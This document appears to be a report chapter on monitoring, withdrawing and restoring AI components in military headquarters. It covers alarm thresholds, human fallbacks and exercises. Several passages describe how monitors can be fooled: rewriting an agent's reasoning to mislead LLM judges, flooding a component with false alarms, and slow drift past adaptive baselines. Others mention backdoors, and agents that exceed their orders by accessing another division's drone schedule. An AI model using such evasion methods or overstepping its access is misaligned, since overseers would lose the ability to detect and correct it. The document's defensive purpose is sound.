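A headquarters should probably start with repeated runs, because staff need to know how much the planner's output normally varies before they can monitor it for changes. Suppose they give the planner the same situation 100 times, and it sends the reserve north in 85 of them. A month later they run the case 20 more times. If the planner sends the reserve north 14 times, they have little cause for concern, since a result that low would occur about 7% of the time even if the planner had not changed. Ten times would be alarming, because a result that low would occur by chance in only about one in 4,000 sets of 20 runs.

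Researchers who don't check whether an effect is larger than the variation between runs can mistake chance for improvement. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than this variation.

Checking an agent's steps by hand is slow, so some researchers use a language model as the judge, with discouraging results. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task, and other work found that verdicts changed when researchers reworded the scoring guide. Changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, so an enemy who can influence what the agent writes may also be able to influence the judge. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to pick out runs for closer inspection, not to certify a system,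 which seems right.

They don't assess how to restore supervisability, because that requires experiments on people and a stable baseline for comparison. This is a large omission, since programmes such as the Pentagon's Agent Network promise human oversight as well as rigorous testing.

In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose a timeline for the remaining work in Europe, with basic adversarial testing in 2026–27, step-by-step certification in 2027–29, and validation under realistic conditions in 2029–30. They work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers to help with this work, so they have an interest in the programme, though not obviously in a slow one. If the roadmap is roughly right for other countries too, armed forces will be using agents for several years before mature tests for them exist, and will have to rely more on monitoring.

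### Five checks on a component in use

Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring AI and often didn't know what to measure. A headquarters can still run five kinds of check, but each misses some of the five failure cases.

| Check | Loss | Silent degradation | Deceived inputs | Compromise | Agent exceeding its orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
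| Known answers | Yes | Often | No | Only if a test case contains the trigger | No |
| An independent source | Yes | Often | Often, if the enemy hasn't deceived that source too | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Unusual inputs | No | Sometimes, and early | Only crude deception | Rarely | No |
| Action logs | Yes | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Yes, if somebody acts on them |
| Version and supplier | No | Only when an update causes it | No | Tampering after approval | No |

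The staff test the sorter by mixing in urgent reports whose correct handling they already know. At five an hour, they have 20 results after four hours. A sorter that is working normally and misses 5% of urgent reports has a 1.6% chance of missing four or more of those 20. If it has degraded until it misses 30%, that chance rises to 89%. An alarm set at four misses would therefore usually catch this degradation within one four-hour watch.

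Somebody has to remove these test reports before anyone acts on them, as with the errors planted to test reviewers. The reports must also cover the subjects an enemy would most want to hide. If a backdoor makes the sorter drop reports about the northern crossing, test reports about fuel convoys won't reveal it. The method doesn't help much with the option planner, because nobody knows the correct answers. Rao and colleagues list the lack of verified answers as a barrier to monitoring in general, because such answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist.

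Comparison with an independent source is the only check that is much use against deceptive inputs, provided the source gathers its information differently, as a patrol at the crossing does.

Richard and colleagues also describe a frozen twin, a copy of the system kept exactly as testers approved it. The staff feed it a sample of the live inputs and compare its output with the working copy's. Differences show how far accumulated memory has changed the agent's behaviour. The comparison won't reveal a decoy, or a backdoor that was already there at approval.

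**Unusual inputs.** Software can watch for inputs unlike the training data. When the enemy began moving troops in civilian vans, a count of reports that mention vans would have risen before anyone knew that the sorter was misfiling them. But this kind of software can flag unusual reports that the sorter handles correctly, and it can miss a good decoy because the decoy looks ordinary. Larwood and colleagues add that it can be hard to detect when a system is nearing the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and that checking where those limits lie is an open research problem.

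A log of the agent's requests would show the planner opening the neighbouring division's drone schedule. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. A simple rule should also flag forbidden requests immediately, because nobody will read thousands of lines a day. Participants in NIST's workshops found it difficult to combine logs from equipment in several places, and battalions that keep losing their links will find it harder still. Logs also show what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. To help find the cause, investigators can replay the recorded inputs with one changed and see whether the agent makes the same mistake.

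The staff compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the approved version, which reveals unannounced updates and tampering after delivery. This comparison misses flaws in the approved version. It also misses changes in an agent's memory, which don't alter the program files. The staff also require suppliers to announce changes, and they repeat the tests after every update. If a headquarters delays every update for a month of testing, it will be running software with known security holes, so it needs a short set of tests that it can finish in an hour or two.

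Published detection rates for agents warrant caution. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a monitor that passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven drifted ones, but this was in a simulation where the drift was very obvious. The drifted agents scored at least 3.3 times the alarm threshold, and the healthy ones scored no more than about 0.9 times the threshold. The sample was also tiny. A monitor that catches only 65% of drifted agents would still catch all seven about 5% of the time, and one that falsely flags 26% of healthy agents would still pass all ten about 5% of the time.

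In *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), Richard and colleagues draw on Rath's work on agent drift. They report that Rath found drift reduced task success by 42% and typically began after 73 interactions, but this work is similarly limited because all 847 workflows were simulations.

### When an alarm justifies withdrawal

Suppose an enemy has compromised the sorter in 1 hour out of every 1,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the compromised hours and in 1% of the healthy ones. Over 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, the staff would see this on average:

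| State of the sorter | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 10 | 9.5 |
| Healthy | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

After an alarm, the chance that the sorter is compromised is 9.5 out of 109.4, or about 8.7%. More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the monitor is good, because the sorter is healthy far more often than it is compromised.

The staff should still consider withdrawing the component after an alarm. Let *F* be the harm from withdrawing a healthy component, and *R* the extra harm from keeping a compromised one instead of withdrawing it. If *p* is the chance that the component is compromised, the average harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from withdrawing it and *p* × *R* from keeping it. Withdrawal does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *R*).

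If *R* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 8.7%, the average loss is 1.74 *F* from keeping the sorter and 0.91 *F* from withdrawing it. The staff should therefore withdraw the sorter, although the alarm is probably false.

This means an alarm, and a withdrawal, about every four days. If that exhausts the staff, *F* is higher than they thought, and they should raise the threshold. A better fallback lowers the threshold. If extra readers and a good list of fixed rules halve *F* while *R* stays the same, it falls to 2.4%. With a poor fallback, *R* might be only five times *F*. The threshold would then be 16.7%, and the staff should keep the sorter running after one alarm while they look for more evidence.

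A second check is very valuable if it works differently from the first. Suppose that after an alarm, staff test the sorter on reports whose correct answers are already known. Suppose also that this test is as accurate as the monitor and that its errors are unrelated to the monitor's. If the sorter fails the test, the chance of compromise rises from 8.7% to about 90%. If it passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and staff can put it back into service. Running the same monitor again may add nothing, because whatever set it off the first time could do so again.

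All these numbers are invented, and the rate of compromise is especially hard to estimate because an enemy chooses the timing. But the decision doesn't depend on knowing the exact rate. With the monitor's error rates and *R* at 20 times *F*, withdrawing the sorter after an alarm is right as long as the enemy compromises it in more than about 1 hour in 1,900. On the night of a crossing, 1 hour in 100 might be a better guess, and a single alarm would then mean a 49% chance of compromise.

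The threshold also depends on what has gone wrong. A sorter that has become slightly worse may still be better than having the staff read only 40 of the 120 reports, so *R* may be close to zero. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of research on validating agents, concludes that monitors must distinguish a security problem from a decline in performance.

Few organisations seem to have decided in advance how to respond to an anomaly or when to withdraw a component. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly, and Richard and colleagues describe the threshold for retesting or removing a system as a primary unresolved issue. With a written threshold, the OpenAI staff who let their test continue after the warning in June 2026 might not have decided differently, but they would have had to compare the consequences of pausing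 with those of being wrong.

### Restricting a component instead of removing it

The staff can lower *F* by removing only some of a component's functions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes five levels for military agents, from normal operation down to a safe state in which the agent takes no action on its own. The level depends on a control score between 0 and 1, which is the lowest of six measures, including how much the agent changes its behaviour after a correction and how closely its beliefs match the operator's. Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and a system outside the agent enforces this.

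In Sahoo's example, eight drones watch a river crossing, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64 when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one of them moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score drops to 0.58. After the commander resets that drone's beliefs, the score recovers, and the drones return to normal operation 22 minutes after the deception began.

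The scenario is hypothetical and Sahoo chose the thresholds, so it doesn't show that the method works. It also relies on the commander being right, because the score first falls when the drones assess the target as real and the commander doesn't. If the false data had misled the commander too, their assessments would have matched and the measure comparing them would have stayed high.

The graded levels are still useful if a different check triggers them. After an alarm at the river, officers could personally read every report from the crossings and leave the rest to the sorter until the known-answer test is finished. If the suspect component is an agent, they should also cut its access to other systems while they check it.

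### How an enemy could exploit the alarms

A low threshold gives the enemy a way to switch off a healthy component. If strange but harmless reports set off the monitor, an enemy might provoke an alarm on the night of the crossing without getting into the sorter, and force the staff back to reading 40 reports an hour.

An enemy can also hide a real attack by provoking false alarms. If the enemy raises the false-alarm rate from 1% of healthy hours to 10%, the chance that a component is compromised after an alarm drops from 8.7% to 0.9%. Staff who followed the rule would then ignore every alarm, including the true one. With a threshold of 4.8%, raising the false-alarm rate to just over 1.9% would be enough.

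But a sudden burst of alarms also suggests that an enemy is interested in the sorter, so the staff shouldn't keep assuming that the enemy compromises it in only 1 hour in 1,000. If they raise the estimate to 1 in 100, the chance of compromise is 8.8% even with the higher false-alarm rate, and withdrawal is right again. If the enemy set off the alarms only to get the sorter withdrawn, the staff would be doing what the enemy wants, and they can't tell from the alarms alone whether this is the case.

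A good fallback is the best defence, because the enemy then gains little by forcing staff to use it. The second check should also depend on something the enemy can't reach, such as test reports that the staff wrote and already know the answers to. A flood of strange messages might set off a monitor for unusual inputs, but it wouldn't make a working sorter get the test reports wrong.

Richard and colleagues want to keep outsiders from learning alarm thresholds. They also warn that monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour can end up classifying a slow decline as normal. An enemy could exploit this by changing a component's behaviour a little at a time. The staff should therefore compare the component's current behaviour with a fixed record of its approved behaviour, as well as with its behaviour last week.

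### Who should have the power to withdraw

The watch officer should be able to withdraw a single component immediately, because waiting for permission prolongs the danger and the staff can usually reverse a withdrawal within an hour. Putting the component back should require a second person and a passed check, because restoring a compromised component would do far more harm than leaving a healthy one out for another hour.

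Withdrawing several components at once may disrupt operations much more than withdrawing one, and an enemy may be trying to provoke it. The commander should therefore make this decision if the watch officer can reach them within a few minutes. If not, the watch officer should restrict the suspect components and withdraw the one that could do the most harm.

The commander should also set the ratio of *R* to *F* beforehand. This is a military judgement, because a technician can't tell from the monitor's error rates whether missing an enemy crossing is 20 times as bad as a few hours of sorting by hand. To make it well, the commander has to know how the component tends to fail. CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on, partly so they can recognise failures.

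The supplier and the office that bought the system should advise on whether to withdraw a component but have no say in the decision, because a withdrawal makes the product look bad. An automatic monitor can safely block an agent's forbidden request, but it shouldn't withdraw whole components by itself if an enemy can trigger it.

More than nine in ten withdrawals made under the rule will be false alarms. If the commander complains about each one, officers will start to delay withdrawals, and eventually they will delay during a real compromise. After a false alarm, reviewers should check whether the officer followed the rule and whether the monitor's false alarm rate is still as expected.

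## Falling back to human decision-makers and bringing the AI back

When an AI component stops, or the watch officer withdraws it, people have to take over its work. In the last of RAND Europe's four papers, Lucas and colleagues argue that a headquarters can still function, because decision-support software may play only a supporting role. If the AI layer failed, a team where "human analysis remains at its core" could go on making decisions. But suddenly losing the software could make those decisions much worse if it caused paralysis or panic, so staff need extensive training and established ways of working without the software.

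The claim depends almost entirely on the condition about human analysis. An officer who reads every report and uses AI as a second opinion meets that condition, but the river headquarters doesn't, because nobody there reads most of the 100 reports an hour that the sorter files away. The support for the claim is also thin. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Aversa, Cabantous and Haefliger, *When Decision Support Systems Fail*, a case study of a strategic failure in Formula 1 racing. It is better evidence about relying too heavily on a tool than about working without one.

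A closer test came in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the Danish shipping company Maersk. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email while engineers rebuilt the network. The chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that volumes had fallen by only 20% during the ten days of rebuilding. That supports RAND's claim, although the figure comes from the company. Maersk also had staff who still knew how to do the work, and it faced no enemy waiting to exploit the delay.

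### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) is about banks and other regulated firms, which often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby calls this fallback "fictional" unless the firm has enough people for the job, they can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able.

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank then scraps the rules, it cannot monitor payments without the model, even if its risk register lists a fallback. Another firm uses a chatbot to answer customers and can go back to people as long as it employs enough of them to take the calls. Shelby thinks the main danger there is the temptation to cut those jobs.

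Shelby's examples are hypothetical, and the paper has no data on how often fallbacks fail. The argument still applies to a headquarters, probably more strongly, because an enemy can choose when the fallback has to work.

The U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps would have trouble passing this test. It reportedly used Maven to do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000, so if Maven stopped, 20 people using the old methods could do about 1% of the work. They could do more if some of the saving came from other improvements, such as better communications, but the corps would have far too few people either way. It could still make decisions, as RAND says, but only about a small fraction of the targets.

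Staff kept in reserve to take over reading from the AI seem wasteful while it works. In the second RAND Europe paper, Lucas and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which designing command and control for one setting makes it efficient but less flexible and resilient.

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on people to provide resilience when technology fails, but it also proposes automating some staff activities and expects AI to "largely replace human effort" in some of them. These aims are compatible only if somebody checks, before cutting a post, whether a fallback depends on the person who holds it.

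### The first hour

Paralysis is most likely when nobody knows who should do what next. For chaotic situations, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends acting first and then observing the result, because delay may do harm. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that in a crisis people's attention becomes more selective and they tolerate less complexity. The first steps should therefore fit on a card, and staff should practise them beforehand.

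The watch officer first tells everyone who uses the component's output that the component is out of use, when it last passed a check, and which fallback now applies. This includes neighbouring headquarters, which may be planning from the same output. Without an announcement, some staff may keep working from output that others no longer trust.

A code word can get this announcement through on a poor link. But an enemy who learned the code word could push the headquarters into its slowest way of working, so recipients must be able to confirm who sent it. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a highly resilient messaging system as the "last system standing", with a feature that prevents senders from later denying sending a message. That system would suit this announcement well.

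Next, the staff hold every irreversible order that relied on the suspect output and that units haven't yet carried out. Suppose the reserve is about to march north because of an AI summary. An officer reads the original reports behind the summary, along with any others the sorter filed from the same area. That might be ten reports, which take 15 minutes to read. Holding an order can also be dangerous, since a reserve that halts on an open road is an easy target. The commander should therefore be able to overrule the hold.

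How far back the staff must look depends on the failure. After a simple power cut, the last few outputs are probably sound. If the sorter has failed a test with known answers, every output since the last test it passed is suspect, and the staff need a record of which decisions used which outputs. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that AI could keep such a record by tracking decisions and the reasons for them, partly from staff conversations. This would be very useful, unless the AI keeping the record is the suspect component. A simple precaution is to write the numbers of the supporting reports on every order.

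The headquarters then has to reduce its workload. It can cancel routine briefings, ask battalions to hold back reports that can wait, and draw up two options instead of three. It also switches to products that people can make by hand, such as a marked map and a half-page summary.

Staff may readily accept simpler tools they already know. Lucas and colleagues describe BCS3, a US Army logistics system with a three-dimensional display. Users largely abandoned it for spreadsheets and basic databases because they found it frustrating, not because it had broken down. RAND also suggests that a force could keep an older system as the fallback for its replacement, but this only works if staff remember how to use it.

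The products must also work when communications are poor. The UK Ministry of Defence wants ways of operating that need little data or work over an intermittent link. A hundred-word summary will get through on a link that can't carry a live map. Lucas and colleagues suggest simple visual or audible signals for when even that fails.

Such methods worked in a US war game, Millennium Challenge 2002, in which the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side. When the American side attacked his modern communications, he sent orders by motorcycle messenger and used light signals to launch aircraft. His forces then sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. Real messengers might have fared worse under fire, and Van Riper had prepared these methods in advance.

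The last step is to delegate, using the table of authority that the headquarters drew up beforehand. Delegation can also reduce how much headquarters has to read. Suppose 80 of the 120 reports an hour come from four battalions' patrols. If each battalion reads its 20 reports and passes on the five most important, headquarters receives only 60 an hour.

If headquarters delegates decisions, it may no longer notice that two battalions have reported the same column. Lucas and colleagues list other risks, including slower decisions, duplicated work and subordinates who pursue conflicting aims. They expect people to need trial and error to get used to new hierarchies, and that should happen before a battle.

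### Whether the staff can keep up

These steps help for an hour or two. After that, the fallback works only if people can read the important reports as fast as they arrive.

Without the sorter, 120 reports arrive each hour and the staff read 40, so 240 are waiting after three hours. If 12 of the 120 need a decision, staff who read in order of arrival will reach only about four of them in the first hour.

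The sorter's backup, a simple written rule that marks reports as urgent if they contain words such as "boats" or "crossing", would help a lot. If it marks 30 reports an hour, the staff can read all of them and ten others. If those 30 include ten of the 12 that need a decision, the staff see ten on time instead of four. The backlog is still 240 after three hours, but most of those reports can wait.

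This no longer works if the staff are out of practice and can read only 20 an hour, because even the urgent queue then grows by ten an hour.

| | No rule, 40 read an hour | Rule, 40 read an hour | Rule, 20 read an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports needing a decision that staff read in the first hour | About 4 of 12 | About 10 of 12 | About 7 of 12 |
| Urgent reports waiting after three hours | Unknown, among 240 unread | None | 30 |
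| Wait for the newest urgent report after three hours | Six hours | Minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time left each hour for other checks | None | Ten reports | None |

After 12 hours at the slower speed, 120 urgent reports are waiting and the newest will wait six hours. Without the rule, the headquarters would have fallen this far behind on urgent reports in three hours.

Staff need spare time after withdrawing the sorter because they must also recheck its earlier work. Suppose they suspect its last four hours of work, in which it filed 400 reports, 60 of them urgent under the written rule. Staff who can read ten extra reports an hour will finish rechecking the urgent ones in six hours. The slower staff, who have no time to spare, will never finish, so they must either leave some orders on hold or let them go ahead unchecked.

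More people can make up for lost skill. If four officers used to read ten reports an hour each and now read five, the headquarters needs six officers to handle 30 an hour, and it has to know where the other two will come from.

Even practised staff may fall behind on the night of a crossing, when the rule might mark 60 reports an hour as urgent. The card should include a stricter rule for such nights, perhaps one that marks only reports from the crossings. The commander should know in advance that the stricter rule will miss more urgent reports.

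Even the ordinary rule misses two of every 12 reports that need a decision (17%), which is worse than a healthy sorter, which misses 5%, but better than the badly degraded one, which misses 30%. The commander needs this comparison to set the threshold for withdrawing the sorter.

### How skills fade

The fall from 40 reports an hour to 20 is invented. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast staff officers lose such skills, but research on other jobs gives some idea.

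Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with examinations from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

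That is a fall of about a fifth in three months, but skill loss may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. In the 734 examinations where they had AI, they found adenomas in 25.3%, which was also below the original rate. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the patients or the workload had changed.

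The result applies best to analysts who watch drone video while software flags objects for them, because they, like the doctors in the study, have to spot small things in moving images. It is weaker evidence about reading reports or planning. The study measured how often doctors found something, not how fast they worked, but if reading speed also fell by a fifth, the river staff would manage 32 reports an hour, just enough for the 30 urgent ones.

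Experiments with airline pilots are more useful for planning because they separate physical skill from thinking. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

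Haslbeck and Hoermann were less reassuring about hand-flying in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. Their results may differ from the earlier study's because they had a much larger sample and tested finer control. But they compared existing groups of pilots, which may have differed in more than practice.

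The problems with thinking that Casner's study found in pilots are the more worrying result for a headquarters, because staff work is mostly keeping track of a situation and deciding what to do next. Airline pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks, while many staff officers have no similar test of working without AI. But an officer who gets stuck can usually ask a colleague and take a few minutes, which a pilot on approach can't do.

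The doctors and pilots in these studies had all learned their jobs before they relied so heavily on the technology. The U.S. Navy's experience with celestial navigation is closer to the case of people who never learned the skill. The Naval Academy dropped its course in 1998, and the *Capital Gazette*, an Annapolis newspaper, reported in 2015 that the Navy had ended all training in it in 2006. The Navy brought the training back for ship navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt GPS. People who joined in the years between would have had to learn the skill from scratch.

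The Navy's decision shows that restoring a lost skill can take years, although it doesn't measure skill loss. The Navy also had an easier job than a headquarters would, because celestial navigation is an old technique with textbooks and fixed procedures. There may be no such textbook for sorting 120 reports an hour by hand. The staff should write one while they still have people who have done this work.

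A fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the technology it replaces. A navigator with a sextant can typically fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is good enough in mid-ocean but not in a narrow harbour entrance. Similarly, the river staff can practise the few decisions they would have to make by hand and accept worse results on the rest.

### Exercises with the AI switched off or wrong

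The UK Ministry of Defence wants forces to regularly practise switching to more resilient ways of operating. For AI, the simplest exercise is a watch with the sorter off and everyone told beforehand. Staff can then practise losing it without warning. In the hardest and most useful exercise, the sorter keeps running but produces false output, because staff who have only practised with a blank screen haven't practised spotting errors.

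A headquarters can practice working without its AI sorter during normal work without much danger. The sorter keeps running where the staff can't see it, and a safety officer compares its choices with theirs and tells them if they miss something important. Exercises that give the staff false output are riskier and belong in a simulation, because someone might act on the output before the safety officer can stop them.

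Suppose three teams share the 42 four-hour watches in a week. If each team works one watch a week without the sorter, the exercises take up three watches, or about 7% of the total. That is a real burden, but a much smaller one than permanently doubling the staff.

The exercises should measure:

- the time between the first bad output and the announcement that the component is out of use
- how many reports the staff read each hour, and how many important ones they miss
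- how many of the orders that relied on bad output they find and hold
- how often subordinates give conflicting orders after delegation
- how good the decisions are, as judged by outside officers who don't know whether the AI was on.

Each team should also do a comparable exercise with the AI working normally. Half the teams should do this exercise first, because if every team started with it, they would all have had more practice by the time they worked without the AI.

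One four-hour watch is enough to tell whether a team reads 40 reports an hour or 20, since the totals would be 160 and 80. Learning how reliably teams notice false output takes many more exercises, because each exercise gives only one result. If a team notices in four exercises out of five, its true success rate could be from about 28% to over 99%. A force will therefore have to combine results from many teams.

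Honest results may be hard to get. Lucas and colleagues report pressure at every level of British defence to avoid or hide failure. A commander who expects a poor result to harm their career will be tempted to warn the staff or choose an easy scenario. An outside team should therefore run at least some of the exercises and keep the scores out of promotion files.

Armed forces appear to have published no results from exercises that measure how a headquarters performs after losing its AI or receiving false output from it. The closest figures come from people who planned without AI in the US Air Force's DASH trials. But those people had not suddenly lost a tool they relied on, so the figures don't measure paralysis or panic. Secrecy may partly explain the lack of published results, because an enemy could use them to judge how much it would gain by disabling the AI. Armed forces could still publish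 their methods without the scores.

### Bringing the component back

Tired staff will want the sorter back as soon as it starts again. The watch officer should keep the fallback going until somebody knows why it failed, because the repair depends on the cause.

If the sorter got worse because the enemy began using civilian vans, reinstalling the approved version won't fix the weakness. If the enemy tampered with the sorter, engineers must find out when, or they may restore a copy made after the tampering.

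They also need a clean copy to restore. Maersk nearly didn't have one. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Andy Greenberg, *Wired*, 2018) describes how the malware wiped all the servers that controlled access to the company's network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. A headquarters should deliberately keep a copy offline, along with the digital fingerprint of the approved version.

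The restored software also has to catch up. After three hours, the sorter has missed 360 reports, and the combiner still shows units where they were before the failure. Staff must enter their handwritten changes, and the system must process the missed reports in order.

Catching up also lets the staff test the sorter. They judged 120 of those reports without the AI's help, so they can compare their decisions with the sorter's. This is better evidence than a comparison in normal service, when officers mainly see the reports the sorter has chosen for them.

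The next step is to run the sorter in parallel, processing live reports while the staff continue to use the fallback. The staff shouldn't see its choices until they have made their own. If they find ten reports an hour that need a decision, a four-hour watch gives them 40 to compare. Suppose they will accept the sorter if it misses no more than five of those.

| Sorter's true miss rate | Chance that it passes |
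|---|---|
| 5%, its normal rate | 99% |
| 15%, partly repaired | 43% |
| 30%, still badly degraded | Less than 1% |

One watch is therefore enough to detect a sorter that is still badly degraded, but not one that engineers have only partly repaired. A second watch would help. The comparison also covers mainly reports that the written rule picked out, which may be the easiest to recognise, so the staff should add test reports that need a decision but don't mention boats or crossings.

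Parallel running won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear, so the conditions for bringing a component back should depend on what went wrong.

| Cause of failure | What must be true before the component returns |
|---|---|
| Loss | The staff know why it stopped, and it has processed the reports it missed |
| Silent degradation | An updated version has passed tests on recent reports, including the kind it got wrong |
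| Deceived inputs | The staff know which inputs the enemy reached, and have another source for the same area |
| Compromise | Engineers have closed the enemy's way in and restored a copy from before the tampering |
| An agent exceeding its orders | A separate system now blocks the action, and the agent has repeated the original task safely in a simulation |

Sometimes engineers won't find the cause. If they suspect compromise, the component should stay out of service and the headquarters should switch to another supplier's model, which is quick only if somebody has prepared for it. If they have good reason to rule out compromise, the sorter could go back to handling reports from quiet areas while officers continue to read every report from the crossings.

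A commander may want the sorter back early on the night of a crossing, when the staff are falling further behind every hour. Restoring it early can be the right decision after a simple power failure, but it is much more dangerous after a suspected compromise, which an enemy may have timed for that night.

For the first few days after the sorter returns to service, officers should check more of the reports it files away than usual and keep the written rule ready. They should also compare the outage with their last exercise. If they read only 20 reports an hour during the outage and the plan assumed 40, the commander has to add readers, add practice, or change the plan.
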